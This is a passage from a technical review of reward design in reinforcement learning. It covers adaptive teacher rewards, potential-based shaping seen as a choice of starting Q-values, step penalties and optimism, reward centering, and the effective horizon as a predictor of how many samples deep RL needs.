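A teacher who maximised only the score could easily change what the agent ought to do. For the beginner, the highest-scoring reward between −3 and 3 is 3, 3 and −3, which makes the middle action as good as the best one. Devidze and colleagues therefore require that, for every state and action,

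new advantage ≤ original advantage,

where both are advantages of the target policy, calculated with the full discounted future. Every wrong action has to cost at least as much as it did before. If the target policy was optimal originally, it remains so, and no policy that was suboptimal becomes optimal. The original reward always meets the condition, so the teacher has at least one reward to choose from.

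The 2024 condition is a stricter version of Skalse and colleagues' recipe, which lets wrong actions fall short of the best one by any amount. It also prevents any action gap from shrinking. The 2021 condition is more lenient, since each wrong action only has to fall short by at least the state's original action gap. If the three actions are the whole task, the 2024 condition requires the middle action to earn at least 1 less than the best one, and the worst action at least 3 less. The rewards 3, 2 and −3 satisfy this, and so do 3, −3 and −3.

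### Why not pay out the advantages?

The teacher needs the target policy's advantages to calculate the score, so it could give them to the learner as rewards. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that this would make learning trivial.

Part of the answer is in the table. The advantages use only half of the permitted range, and even when stretched to fill it, they aren't the best choice for either learner. But the gain from a better choice is small, given that the teacher has to monitor the learner throughout training. More importantly, the teacher may not be free to set a separate reward for every state and action. A robot's reward might have to follow a list of subgoals, and a student in an educational game needs feedback that makes sense.

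In the 2024 version of the four-room task, the reward can depend only on the action and on which of ten regions the agent is in, so the teacher has 40 numbers to set. Cells in the same region must share their rewards even if the correct actions differ. Suppose "up" is correct in one cell and "right" in its neighbour in the same region, and the two cells have equal gaps and visit frequencies. Any reward that favours "up" helps in the first cell and hurts in the second. If the learner is already right 90 per cent of the time in the first cell and 50 per cent in the second, the second gets nearly eight times the weight. The teacher should then favour "right", as far as the constraints allow, and switch to "up" if the learner becomes weaker in the first cell. A fixed reward can't switch, so adaptation helps most when the reward has to be simple.

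### A theorem about a short-sighted learner

Devidze and colleagues also prove that their method can work quickly, but in a setting without those limits, where only the size of the reward is restricted. The learner starts by choosing actions at random. After each new reward, it switches entirely to the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. The theorem states that this learner reaches the best action in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions.

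With advantages of 0, −1 and −3, the first reward is 3 for the best and middle actions and −3 for the worst, so the learner drops the worst action. In the second round, the teacher penalises the middle action. The worst action now has zero probability, so its reward has no effect on the score, and the general rule in the proof gives such an action the maximum reward. The worst action would therefore tie with the best one and return. In the third round, the middle action would return in its place, and the learner would alternate forever between mixing the best action with the middle one and mixing it with the worst.

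The proof's round-by-round account avoids this by continuing to penalise actions that the learner has dropped, and with that rule the argument works. Each round removes every action that is worse than the average of those remaining, so n actions need at most n − 1 rounds and often far fewer. For example, eight actions with evenly spaced advantages need only three. The argument also treats each state separately, so it assumes that both the learner and the target policy keep visiting every state.

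Even so, the theorem is weak evidence for adapting the reward, because the same learner would find the best action in one round if the teacher used the advantages as a fixed reward.

### The room and key experiments

The experiments are a better test because they restrict the form of the reward. Devidze and colleagues used the four-room grid and a chain version of the key task, where the reward could distinguish only five groups of states. The learner was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. They compared the adaptive reward with three fixed ones: the original reward, a reward that met the constraints but wasn't designed to be informative, and a reward designed with the 2021 measure. They scored every agent under the original reward.

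In one set of runs, the learner began by choosing actions at random. Another set used five learners with different bad habits. These learners chose wrong actions half the time at certain doorways in the grid and 70 per cent of the time in certain states of the chain. The results are averages over 40 runs for the grid and 30 for the chain.

In both tasks, learners converged significantly faster with the adaptive reward than with any fixed reward. In the grid, the advantage was larger for the group with different habits, as the theory predicts. The paper shows these gains as learning curves but doesn't quantify the speed-up. None of the learners began almost certain of a wrong action, the case in which the formula helps least.

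It is less clear how much of the gain came from adapting, because the fixed rewards also differ from the adaptive one in the criterion used to design them. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing any adaptive method with a frozen copy of itself, which here would mean using the 2024 formula to design a reward for the learner's starting policy and then keeping that reward fixed. One result suggests that the reward doesn't need to track the learner closely. The teacher normally revised the reward every five episodes, but revising it only every 100 or 1,000 episodes made results vary less from run to run and didn't affect overall performance.

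In a robotics experiment, *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a second agent as the teacher. The teacher had no access to the right policy. It used the learner's recent results to adjust the weights of several extra rewards, such as those for progress and safe distance.

| Extra rewards | Success in narrow spaces | Success off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights chosen by experts | 80.3% | 34.4% |
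| Randomly changing weights | 76.2% | 12.2% |
| Weights adjusted by the teacher | 82.7% | 76.7% |

Changing the weights was harmful on its own, so the teacher's choices mattered. But the experts' weights may not have been the best fixed ones, especially off-road, so some of the large gain there could come from finding better weights rather than from varying them over time.

### When the reward keeps changing

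A changing reward can also undo what the agent has learned. With potential-based shaping, for example, the potentials may no longer cancel. Suppose every potential in the corridor is 0, and the teacher raises cell 2's potential to 1 just after the agent arrives there. The agent received no shaping reward for entering cell 2, but receives −1 for moving on to cell 3. Bahrpeyma describes a known remedy, which is to use the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves. The agent then receives 0.9 for entering cell 2, which cancels the later −1 after discounting.

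That remedy doesn't help agents that learn from stored experience, because their stored rewards come from potentials that the teacher has since replaced. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. A language model reset the weights of a shaping potential after every episode, while teams of three agents learned from a store of 5,000 past episodes. In a second version, the weights moved only a fifth of the way towards each new setting. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

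| Task | No shaping | Abrupt changes | Smoothed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% |
| Foraging that requires teamwork | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| A small StarCraft battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

The collapse on the first task is striking because the shaping rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the main reward, and each potential would have been harmless if the language model had left it in place. The invariance constraints of Devidze and colleagues have the same limitation. They make every reward in the sequence faithful but don't guarantee that an agent can learn from the sequence. On the foraging task, the agents almost never succeeded without shaping, and even an unstable signal was far better than none.

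How much abrupt changes hurt depends on the learner. When Keddouri and colleagues used a simpler method to combine the agents' Q-values, abrupt changes reduced success on the landmark task only from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent. The results also depend on the amount of smoothing. In single trial runs on that task, moving a fifth of the way to the new reward gave a final success rate of 86 per cent, while moving a tenth of the way gave 42 per cent. The language model was responding to changing instructions rather than to the agents' progress, so the experiment shows the harm of changing a reward without the benefit of fitting it to the learner.

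There is no general rule for how fast a reward can safely change. Bahrpeyma found that researchers choose update rates by trial and error, and that no theory links the rate of change to stability, even for small tabular problems. Devidze and colleagues update the policy more often than the reward for stability, and they too leave the theory to future work.

Devidze's doctoral thesis puts the fixed and adaptive methods in one framework, treating a fixed reward as the case where the teacher ignores the learner's policy. The most demanding requirement of these methods is a teacher who already knows a good policy. The thesis addresses this with a third method, ExploRS, in which the agent designs its own rewards during training. The agent alternates between improving its policy and adjusting an extra reward to increase its return under the original reward. Devidze notes that earlier methods of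 this kind struggle when rewards are very rare, because they have no signal for adjusting the extra reward until the agent first succeeds. ExploRS therefore adds a bonus for exploration.

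## The case that a changed reward mostly changes the learner's starting guesses

Most of the measures discussed so far don't explain why the step penalty helps. It makes learning on a chain much faster, yet it has a longer reward horizon than the goal reward and a lower score on Devidze and colleagues' 2021 measure. Its action gap is wider, but only because its units are larger. A simple, sceptical explanation is that many changes to a reward matter only because they change how the learner's first estimates compare with the true values. If so, a designer could get the same effect by keeping the original reward and changing the Q-table's initial values.

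### Shaping as a choice of starting table

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. Agent A receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ and starts with some table Q₀(s,a). Agent B receives only the original reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences and use the same learning rate, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables.

The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s,a) be the total change in an entry so far. It is zero in both tables at the start, so suppose that it has matched up to some point. The agents now move from s to s′ and receive r from the environment. The error that A corrects, which is the bracket in the Q-learning rule, is

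r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a).

For B it is

r + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two errors are equal. The changes therefore still match after the update.

B's table is thus always A's table plus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent whose choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. Such agents include those that use the greedy rule, the ε-greedy rule (which takes a random action with a small probability ε) or the softmax rule. Φ(s) would affect an agent that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values. For example, adding 10 to Q-values of 1 and 2 would reduce that agent's chance of taking the better action from 67 to 52 per cent. The result also extends to Sarsa, a close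 relative of Q-learning, and to other temporal-difference methods.

In the five-cell corridor, the helpful potential is equivalent to starting the value estimates for both actions in each cell at that cell's true value. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step left from cell 4 lowers the estimate for stepping left from 1 to 0.905, while the estimate for stepping right stays at 1. The misleading potential is equivalent to starting the estimates in the four cells at 4, 3, 2 and 1, which draws the agent away from the goal.

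Scaling a reward can also be treated as a change to the starting table. If a designer multiplies a reward by k, shapes the result with Φ and starts the table at zero, the agent makes the same choices as it would under the original reward with a table that starts at Φ/k. For a tabular Q-learner, then, rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping can differ in learning speed only through the starting table, which is the strongest form of the sceptical view. Wiewiora concludes that in environments with discrete states, designers should simply put the potential in the table.

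Even with a perfect potential, how well shaping works depends on the Q-table's starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential. The right action then has a true Q-value of exactly 0. If the table also starts at 0, trying the right action leaves its entry unchanged, so it stays tied with every action the agent hasn't tried. Starting slightly below 0 breaks the tie, because the right action's entry rises as soon as the agent tries it. The paper gets the same benefit by adjusting the potential, since changing a learner's starting values isn't always easy.

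### Why a step penalty beats a goal reward

With a goal reward and a table of zeros, the agent starts out walking at random. This is slow but manageable on a plain chain, and much slower in a combination lock, where every wrong move sends the agent back to the start. With five cells, the agent needs four correct moves in a row, which takes 30 steps on average. With 60 cells, it takes about 10¹⁸ steps.

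Researchers knew by 1991 that uninformed Q-learning could take exponentially long to find a goal. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the reward or the starting values prevents this. If each step has a penalty of 1 and all Q-values start at zero, the number of steps needed to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The Q-values of tried actions fall below zero, so untried actions look better.

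No learner that starts without knowing what its actions do can guarantee that the steps it needs will grow more slowly than n³, where n is the number of states. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe an environment in which any such learner may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 35,990 for 60 states. Most actions there lead back to earlier states, and an unlucky learner tries all of them before the one that leads forward. Drawing a map can still help in other environments. In another of the paper's examples, Q-learning may need on the order of n³ steps, while a learner that draws a map never needs more than the order of n².

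The other remedy keeps the goal reward and raises the starting values. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) proves that a table of values that starts at 1 and is rewarded at the goal has the same cubic limit as one that starts at 0 and is penalised for each action.

Sowerby and colleagues' 60-state chain shows how closely the two remedies are related. Rewards there depend on the state the agent is in, so the goal's reward of 1 comes one discounted step after the last move. An action that leads to the goal in d steps has a Q-value of γᵈ under the goal reward. Under the step penalty, its Q-value is −(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹), which equals (γᵈ − 1)/(1 − γ). Therefore

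step-penalty Q = (goal-reward Q − 1) / (1 − γ).

A penalised entry of 0 thus corresponds to a goal-rewarded entry of 1, which is the value of the goal and the highest value on the chain. This correspondence between the two tables continues to hold during learning. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the first update lowers a penalised entry from 0 to −0.5, which converts to 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. A goal-rewarded entry that starts at 1 falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 1), which is also 0.975.

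| Reward function | Table starts at | Equivalent start under a goal reward of 1 | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| 20 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0.0485 |
| −1 for every step | 0 | 1 | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal and −1 for every other step | 0 | 0.952 | 0.0509 |
| 1 at the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.0024 |

The gaps that Sowerby and colleagues published for the goal reward and the step penalty differ by a factor of about 20, as the formula predicts (1/(1 − 0.95) = 20). The speed-up comes from optimism, because optimism alone (the last row) gives exactly the same behaviour as the step penalty, and a wider gap alone (the second row) doesn't help. The combined reward also fits this explanation. Its equivalent start of 0.952 is just above 0.95, the highest Q-value of any move on the chain, so the agent is still optimistic and learns about as fast as with the step penalty alone.

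The penalty speeds up learning without making the first guesses more accurate. In the leftmost state, the goal-rewarded learner's entry for stepping right starts off wrong by about 20 times the action gap, while the penalised learner's is wrong by about 390 times the gap. The penalised learner is still much faster because its errors all make whatever it hasn't tried look attractive.

Koenig and Simmons's cubic limit covers only the search for the goal, not the time to learn the shortest path, and it assumes that actions have predictable results. Koenig explains that when results are random, a run of bad luck can push a good action's entry in the table below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try that action again. The agent also has to use a learning rate below 1 and repeat each action many times, and the number of repetitions depends on how high the table's initial values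 were.

### Shaping for a learner that is already optimistic

If shaping works mainly by correcting a poor starting table, it should help less with a learner that explores well without a starting table. Dai and Walter (2019) study such a learner, UCRL2, in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*. UCRL2 tracks which models of the environment are plausible given its data and acts on the most favourable one. It aims to maximise average reward per step in a task that never ends.

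The established regret bound for UCRL2 depends on the *diameter*, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The diameter doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound is the same for every reward function. Dai and Walter replaced the diameter with a quantity that does depend on the reward. If r_max is the largest possible reward, the agent gives up (r_max − reward) at each step. Let c(s,s′) be the smallest expected total the agent can give up on the way from s to s′. The *maximum expected hitting cost*, κ, is the largest c(s,s′) over all pairs of states.

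For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 · max(1, κ) · S · √( A T log(T/δ) ),

with S states and A actions. The corresponding bound on sample complexity grows with κ², so halving κ would cut it to roughly a quarter.

The paper's example has two states. One action stays in the current state, and the other crosses between the states with a probability of 0.05. The reward per step is 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second, whichever action the agent takes. Crossing takes 20 steps on average, so the expected total shortfall from the maximum reward of 1 per step is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 when crossing from the first state and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 when crossing from the second. κ is the larger of these, 2.2. If the second state is given a potential of 0.1, trying to cross from the first state gives an average reward of 0.895,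 while staying gives 0.89. In the second state, staying gives 0.90 and trying to cross gives 0.895. The expected reward from a single step now shows which action is right in each state, but κ falls only to 2.1, which is now the shortfall in both directions.

Shaping can't do much better in general. By the telescoping sum, here without discounting, a potential φ changes the cost of each trip to

c(s,s′) + φ(s) − φ(s′).

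The cost of the return trip changes by the opposite amount, so the cost of the round trip stays the same. For the pair of states with the highest cost κ before shaping, the round trip has a cost of at least κ, because no trip has a negative cost. At least one direction therefore still has a cost of κ/2 or more after shaping, so shaping can at best halve κ. Removing a potential is also a form of shaping, so shaping can at worst double κ. In the two-state example, κ would nearly halve if the second state gave almost the maximum reward.

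The theorem requires κ to be finite, the best average reward to be below r_max, and the shaped rewards to stay between 0 and r_max. If a step and its reverse both have reward 0, as in most of the corridor, their shaping terms add up to zero, so any difference in potential between the two states makes one of the shaped rewards negative. To use shaping there, a designer would first have to widen the permitted range, which also changes the costs.

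In a later thesis, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Dai calls the factor of two surprising. The factor supports the sceptical view, since this learner has no starting Q-table for shaping to improve. But it limits how much an upper bound on regret can change, and actual regret could change by more or less than the bound does.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Dai and Walter stress that their result applies mainly to algorithms whose regret depends on κ. They think shaping could help more when rewards are discounted, or with a learner such as Sarsa that explores by occasionally moving at random. Such learners have no built-in optimism, so a good potential can compensate for that lack. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites 2022 research showing that the important factor for ε-greedy learners is how optimistic the starting values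 are compared with the potential. It also cites a proof that certain forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

The sceptical argument also applies only to scaling and shaping. A penalty of 1 for each step to the left gives the corridor an action gap of 1 in every cell, and no starting table could produce that gap under the goal reward. The argument doesn't cover HuRL either, because HuRL lowers the discount factor as well as changing the reward.

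Neural networks are a more common exception. A designer can fill in a table one entry at a time, but a network computes all its Q-values from shared weights. Setting a constant in the last layer can raise every output equally, but if the potential differs between states, the network would first have to be trained to reproduce it. Some networks may be unable to represent it. For example, an agent that can't tell cells 1 to 4 of the corridor apart has only one entry per action for all four, so it can't store four different starting values. The shaping reward still works for this agent because a step right always gives a reward of 0 and a step left always gives less. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may be useful for this kind of agent.

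Even if a network could start at the right values, it might not keep them. The proof requires equal errors to cause equal changes, which holds for a table and for a linear approximation that can represent the potential. In a deep network, the effect of an update depends on the current weights, so if two networks start out differing by Φ, that difference soon changes. An update in one state also changes the estimates in others, including states the agent has never visited. Q-learning then uses those estimates as targets for further updates (bootstrapping), which spreads the difference. A shaping reward, by contrast, supplies the potential again at every step.

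### Adding a constant to every reward

The simplest way to test the sceptical view in deep networks is to add the same number b to every reward. If a task never ends, this raises every true Q-value by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and leaves the action gaps and optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 lowers all the true values by 50, so the initial estimates of a network whose outputs start near zero become about 50 points more optimistic.

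Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, predicted that negative shifts would help agents explore. They tested this on five tasks. One was driving an underpowered car up a hill, and the other four were finding a way through small grids. DQN did better with a shift of −0.5 than without one. They also tested random network distillation, which adds a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar situations. The usual positive bonus made DQN perform worse. Everything is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus acts as a positive shift and makes the agent pessimistic about actions it hasn't tried. Subtracting a constant to make the bonus negative helped, and subtracting 1.5 worked better than subtracting 1.

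The prediction reverses for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent can't test its guesses, so optimism about actions missing from the data is dangerous. Sun and colleagues trained two standard offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, on 10,000 recorded steps of simulated robots, and found that positive shifts improved learning while negative shifts harmed it. A shift of 8 worked well in most cases, but one CQL task did better with 1 and another with 50. Starting guesses directly explain why opposite signs suit the two kinds of learner, which would be hard to explain if the shifts worked by improving the reward signal itself.

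A third experiment used TD3 on five simulated walking tasks. Sun and colleagues gave it three Q-networks, trained on rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random to guide each round of policy updates. This version beat ordinary TD3 on all five tasks. It also beat a version with three unshifted networks on most of them, so the gain didn't come only from having more networks.

The match between shifts and starting values is only approximate here. Sun and colleagues assume that the network's estimates for very unfamiliar actions stay near zero, which they consider mild. They have no theory for choosing the constant. The formula b/(1 − γ) also fails in tasks that end, because the learner receives the constant more times in longer episodes. A positive shift can then give the learner more total reward for never finishing than for finishing, as the bonus for steps to the right did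 in the corridor. To keep the reward faithful, the designer would have to treat the constant as a potential and set the goal's potential to zero, which also changes the reward for the final step.

### Subtracting the average reward

In tasks that never end, a designer can let the learner find the constant itself. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep a running estimate of the average reward and subtract it from each reward before the usual update. Their argument starts from a result by Blackwell in 1962, which splits the value of a state into three parts:

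value = average reward / (1 − γ) + relative value of the state + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The part of a state's value that is the same for every state doesn't help in choosing actions, but it can be far larger than the rest. Suppose an agent cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 once per cycle. At a discount factor of 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the common 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

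Naik and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs that give rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and occupy a limited number of servers. They recorded the typical size of the learned values late in training.

| Learner | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.8 | 26.6 | 267.9 | 1,434.5 |
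| Q-learning with centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The values at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, which would give values of around 2,700 at 0.999. Ordinary Q-learning had reached only about half of that, which suggests it was still learning the constant. Its performance fell at high discount factors, while the centered version matched or beat it at every one. Naik and colleagues also added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the rewards. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five cases, but the centered version behaved much the same.

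These results support the sceptical view, because the constant has a large effect on learning even though it doesn't affect which action is best. They also show that changing the reward can be more practical than changing the starting values, because nobody knows the average reward in advance and it changes as the policy improves. A constant input to the network (a bias weight) solves the problem less well, because the network has to learn it together with all its other weights.

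*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several deep learning algorithms. On simulated robot tasks, the average improvement in reward per step ranged from 8.5 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Centering also removed the harm done by a large constant in the rewards.

However, centering can change which policies are best in tasks that end. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it leaves a reward of 0 for every step. All policies are then equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

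## Do these measures predict how fast deep reinforcement learning succeeds?

Most of the experiments described so far compare a few rewards in one or two environments, too few to show whether a measure of difficulty works in general. A better test needs many environments in which researchers can both train deep learning agents and calculate the measures exactly. Exact calculation requires a complete table of states, transitions and rewards, and for many standard benchmarks nobody knew the number of states.

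Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built such tables for 155 tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the video games of the Procgen benchmark and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and other objects. Their program tried every action in every state it could reach. To keep the tables manageable, they cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and let agents make only about two decisions per second in most Atari games. All the tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

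They then trained two deep learning algorithms, DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), on every task for up to 5 million steps. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They measured sample complexity as the number of steps an algorithm needs to have at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. PPO solved 95 of the tasks and DQN solved 117.

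### What random play reveals

If an agent in the five-cell corridor with the goal reward takes one step from cell 1 and then acts completely at random, stepping right is worth 0.30 on average and stepping left is worth 0.25. The optimal Q-values are much higher, at 0.73 and 0.66, but the order is the same. The order matches in every cell, so an agent can walk straight to the goal using only the random policy's Q-values.

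Laidlaw and colleagues found that acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, or about two thirds.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values optimal? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The result is less surprising for the MiniGrid tasks, where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal before time runs out. Without discounting, any route that arrives in time is optimal. An action has a value above zero under random play exactly when the agent can still reach the goal after taking it, so the property must hold in all 33 of these tasks. A theorem in the paper's appendix confirms this. The property holds in 71 of the other 122 tasks, or 58 per cent.

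### Searching a little, then playing at random

The finding suggests a very simple learning algorithm, which Laidlaw and colleagues call GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It builds up a list of actions, one step of the episode at a time:

1. Replay the actions already on the list to reach the current state.
2. Try every possible sequence of k actions from there, and finish each episode with random actions. Do this m times for each sequence.
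3. Average the total rewards for each sequence, and add the first action of the best sequence to the list.

With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP makes T decisions, compares Aᵏ sequences for each, and plays m episodes of T steps per sequence. That comes to T²Aᵏm steps. Searching deeper raises k, while averaging more random endings (*rollouts*) raises m. Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth k. The *effective horizon* is

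H = the smallest value of k + log_A(m_k) over all depths k,

and GORP's sample complexity is T²Aᴴ. The logarithm converts rollouts into steps of search. With four actions, for example, 16 rollouts per sequence cost as much as searching two steps deeper.

In an empty MiniGrid room of five by five squares, including the walls, the agent has three actions and 100 steps per episode. Searching one step ahead with two rollouts per action is enough, so the effective horizon is about 1.6 and GORP needs 60,000 environment steps. Trying every sequence of 100 actions could take more than 10⁴⁹ environment steps.

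### Which gap matters

GORP needs more rollouts when the averages it compares are close together. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that a search to depth k would be optimal if GORP knew the averages exactly. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ 6 ln(2TAᵏ) · Q · V\* / gap²

in every state that an optimal policy visits. Here Q is the highest average among the sequences, V\* is the optimal value of the state, and the gap is the difference in average total between the best action and the next best. As in the earlier calculation for independent trials, halving the gap quadruples the number of rollouts, and multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing.

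This gap also differs from the action gap because the agent plays at random after the first k steps instead of optimally. For example, suppose a task has two actions and 20 steps, and one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 while all others earn nothing. At the first step, the optimal Q-values are 1 and 0, so the action gap is the largest possible. Under random play, the right first action leads to the reward only once in 524,288 episodes on average, so the gap that GORP has to detect is about 0.000002. The effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

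A wide action gap thus does little to help a learner that can't yet follow a good first move with more good moves. This supports Devidze and colleagues' view that a reward's usefulness depends on the learner's current policy. GORP can also finish its episodes with a policy other than random play. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies on 82 tasks and used those policies to recalculate the effective horizon. They report that it accurately predicted the change in sample complexity.

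### Ranking the 155 tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon by comparing it with four other bounds on sample complexity. The *worst-case* bound depends only on the number of actions and steps. The *covering length* is the number of episodes a random policy needs to try every action in every state. A bound for optimistic learners multiplies the numbers of states, actions and steps. The *effective planning window* is how far ahead an agent must look to act optimally if it ignores all later rewards. In a deterministic task, this is nearly the same as Laud and DeJong's reward horizon.

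The table shows how well each bound ranks the tasks an algorithm solved (1 is a perfect ranking) and the median factor by which the bound is wrong.

| Bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median error, PPO | Median error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
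| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon is the best measure for ranking the tasks by sample complexity, for both PPO and DQN. For comparison, the two algorithms' actual sample complexities have a rank correlation of 0.77 with each other. The effective planning window also does fairly well, which indirectly supports the reward horizon in deep reinforcement learning.

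The bounds can also predict whether an algorithm will solve a task within 5 million steps. With the best cut-off, the effective horizon is right for 86 per cent of tasks for both PPO and DQN. That is clearly better than the planning window for PPO (75 per cent), but only slightly better for DQN (85 per cent). Always predicting that DQN will succeed would be right for 75 per cent of tasks.

One weakness of GORP is that it learns each step of an episode separately. In a 15-second version of Pong, the effective horizon gives a sample complexity of about 5 billion steps, and GORP took more than 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000, probably because a network that has learned to hit the ball once can use the same skill in the next rally. On seven full-length Atari games, which are too large for tables, GORP still outperformed both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three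 more, even though it uses no neural network. However, the researchers made these games fully deterministic, which GORP requires.

### Predicting the effect of a new reward

The tasks in that comparison differ in length, layout and number of actions as well as in their rewards, but a designer needs to know what happens when only the reward changes. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, using three potentials: minus the distance to the nearest goal, ignoring obstacles; the number of open doors; and the number of objects the agent has picked up at least once. They compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the actual change.

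| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median error, PPO | Median error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 12 |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 12 |
| The other three bounds (no change) | 0 | 0 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.9 |

The paper concludes that the effective horizon "accurately captures the change" from shaping, but these figures support only the weaker claim that it has some ability to rank the changes. For DQN, the planning window's correlation is twice as high. The other three bounds don't depend on the reward, so they always predict that shaping has no effect, yet their median error is the smallest for both algorithms. For DQN, the median actual change was a factor of 1.9, while the effective horizon's median error was a factor of 12.

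The comparison may also leave out the largest effects of shaping, because it includes only tasks that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping. It excludes tasks that the algorithm solved only with shaping or only without it.

### Why the effective horizon moved at all

Potential-based shaping should not change the effective horizon if the potential is zero whenever an episode ends. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such shaping adds a constant to the total reward. GORP compares only total rewards, so it makes the same choices and needs the same number of rollouts with or without shaping.

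In cell 1 of the corridor, the random policy's Q-values are 0.30 and 0.25 without a potential, −0.43 and −0.48 with the helpful potential, and −3.70 and −3.75 with the misleading one. The gap between the two Q-values is 0.055 in all three cases. The effective horizon therefore can't be used to tell a helpful potential from a misleading one, although the reward horizon is 1 with the helpful potential and 17 with the misleading one.

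The appendix to Laidlaw and colleagues' paper suggests why the measure changed anyway. They added Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward but do not describe setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If they didn't, each rollout's total reward also includes the potential of its final state, so a failed rollout scores higher if it ends near the goal.

In the corridor with four-step episodes, no discounting and a reward of 1 at the goal, random play reaches the goal one time in eight after a first step right from cell 1 and never after a step left, so the average totals are 0.125 and 0. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the final potential stays in the total, the averages become 1.5 and 1.0. The gap is four times as wide, but the totals also vary much more. By Laud and DeJong's formula for telling two averages apart, GORP would need about 38 rollouts per action instead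 of 19. Leaving the final potential in the total can therefore make a task look harder even when the potential rewards moves toward the goal.

It can also make the reward unfaithful. Under the potential that counts objects, an agent would earn as much for picking up one object as for reaching the goal. The best policy would then collect every object it could before finishing, even if the original task required none of them.

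Another possible cause is the way Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon. They used upper bounds, and one of the tightest methods works only when each rollout's total reward is either zero or one other fixed number. That is true of the original MiniGrid tasks but generally not of the shaped ones, which need other methods, so the bound may rise even if the task is no harder. They also calculated the effective horizon without discounting, but trained PPO and DQN on MiniGrid with a discount factor of 0.99 because both did significantly worse without one. With that discount factor, the added term is no longer pure potential-based shaping, since it includes an extra 0.01Φ(s′) at every step. An agent ten moves from the goal would receive an extra penalty of about 0.1 per step.

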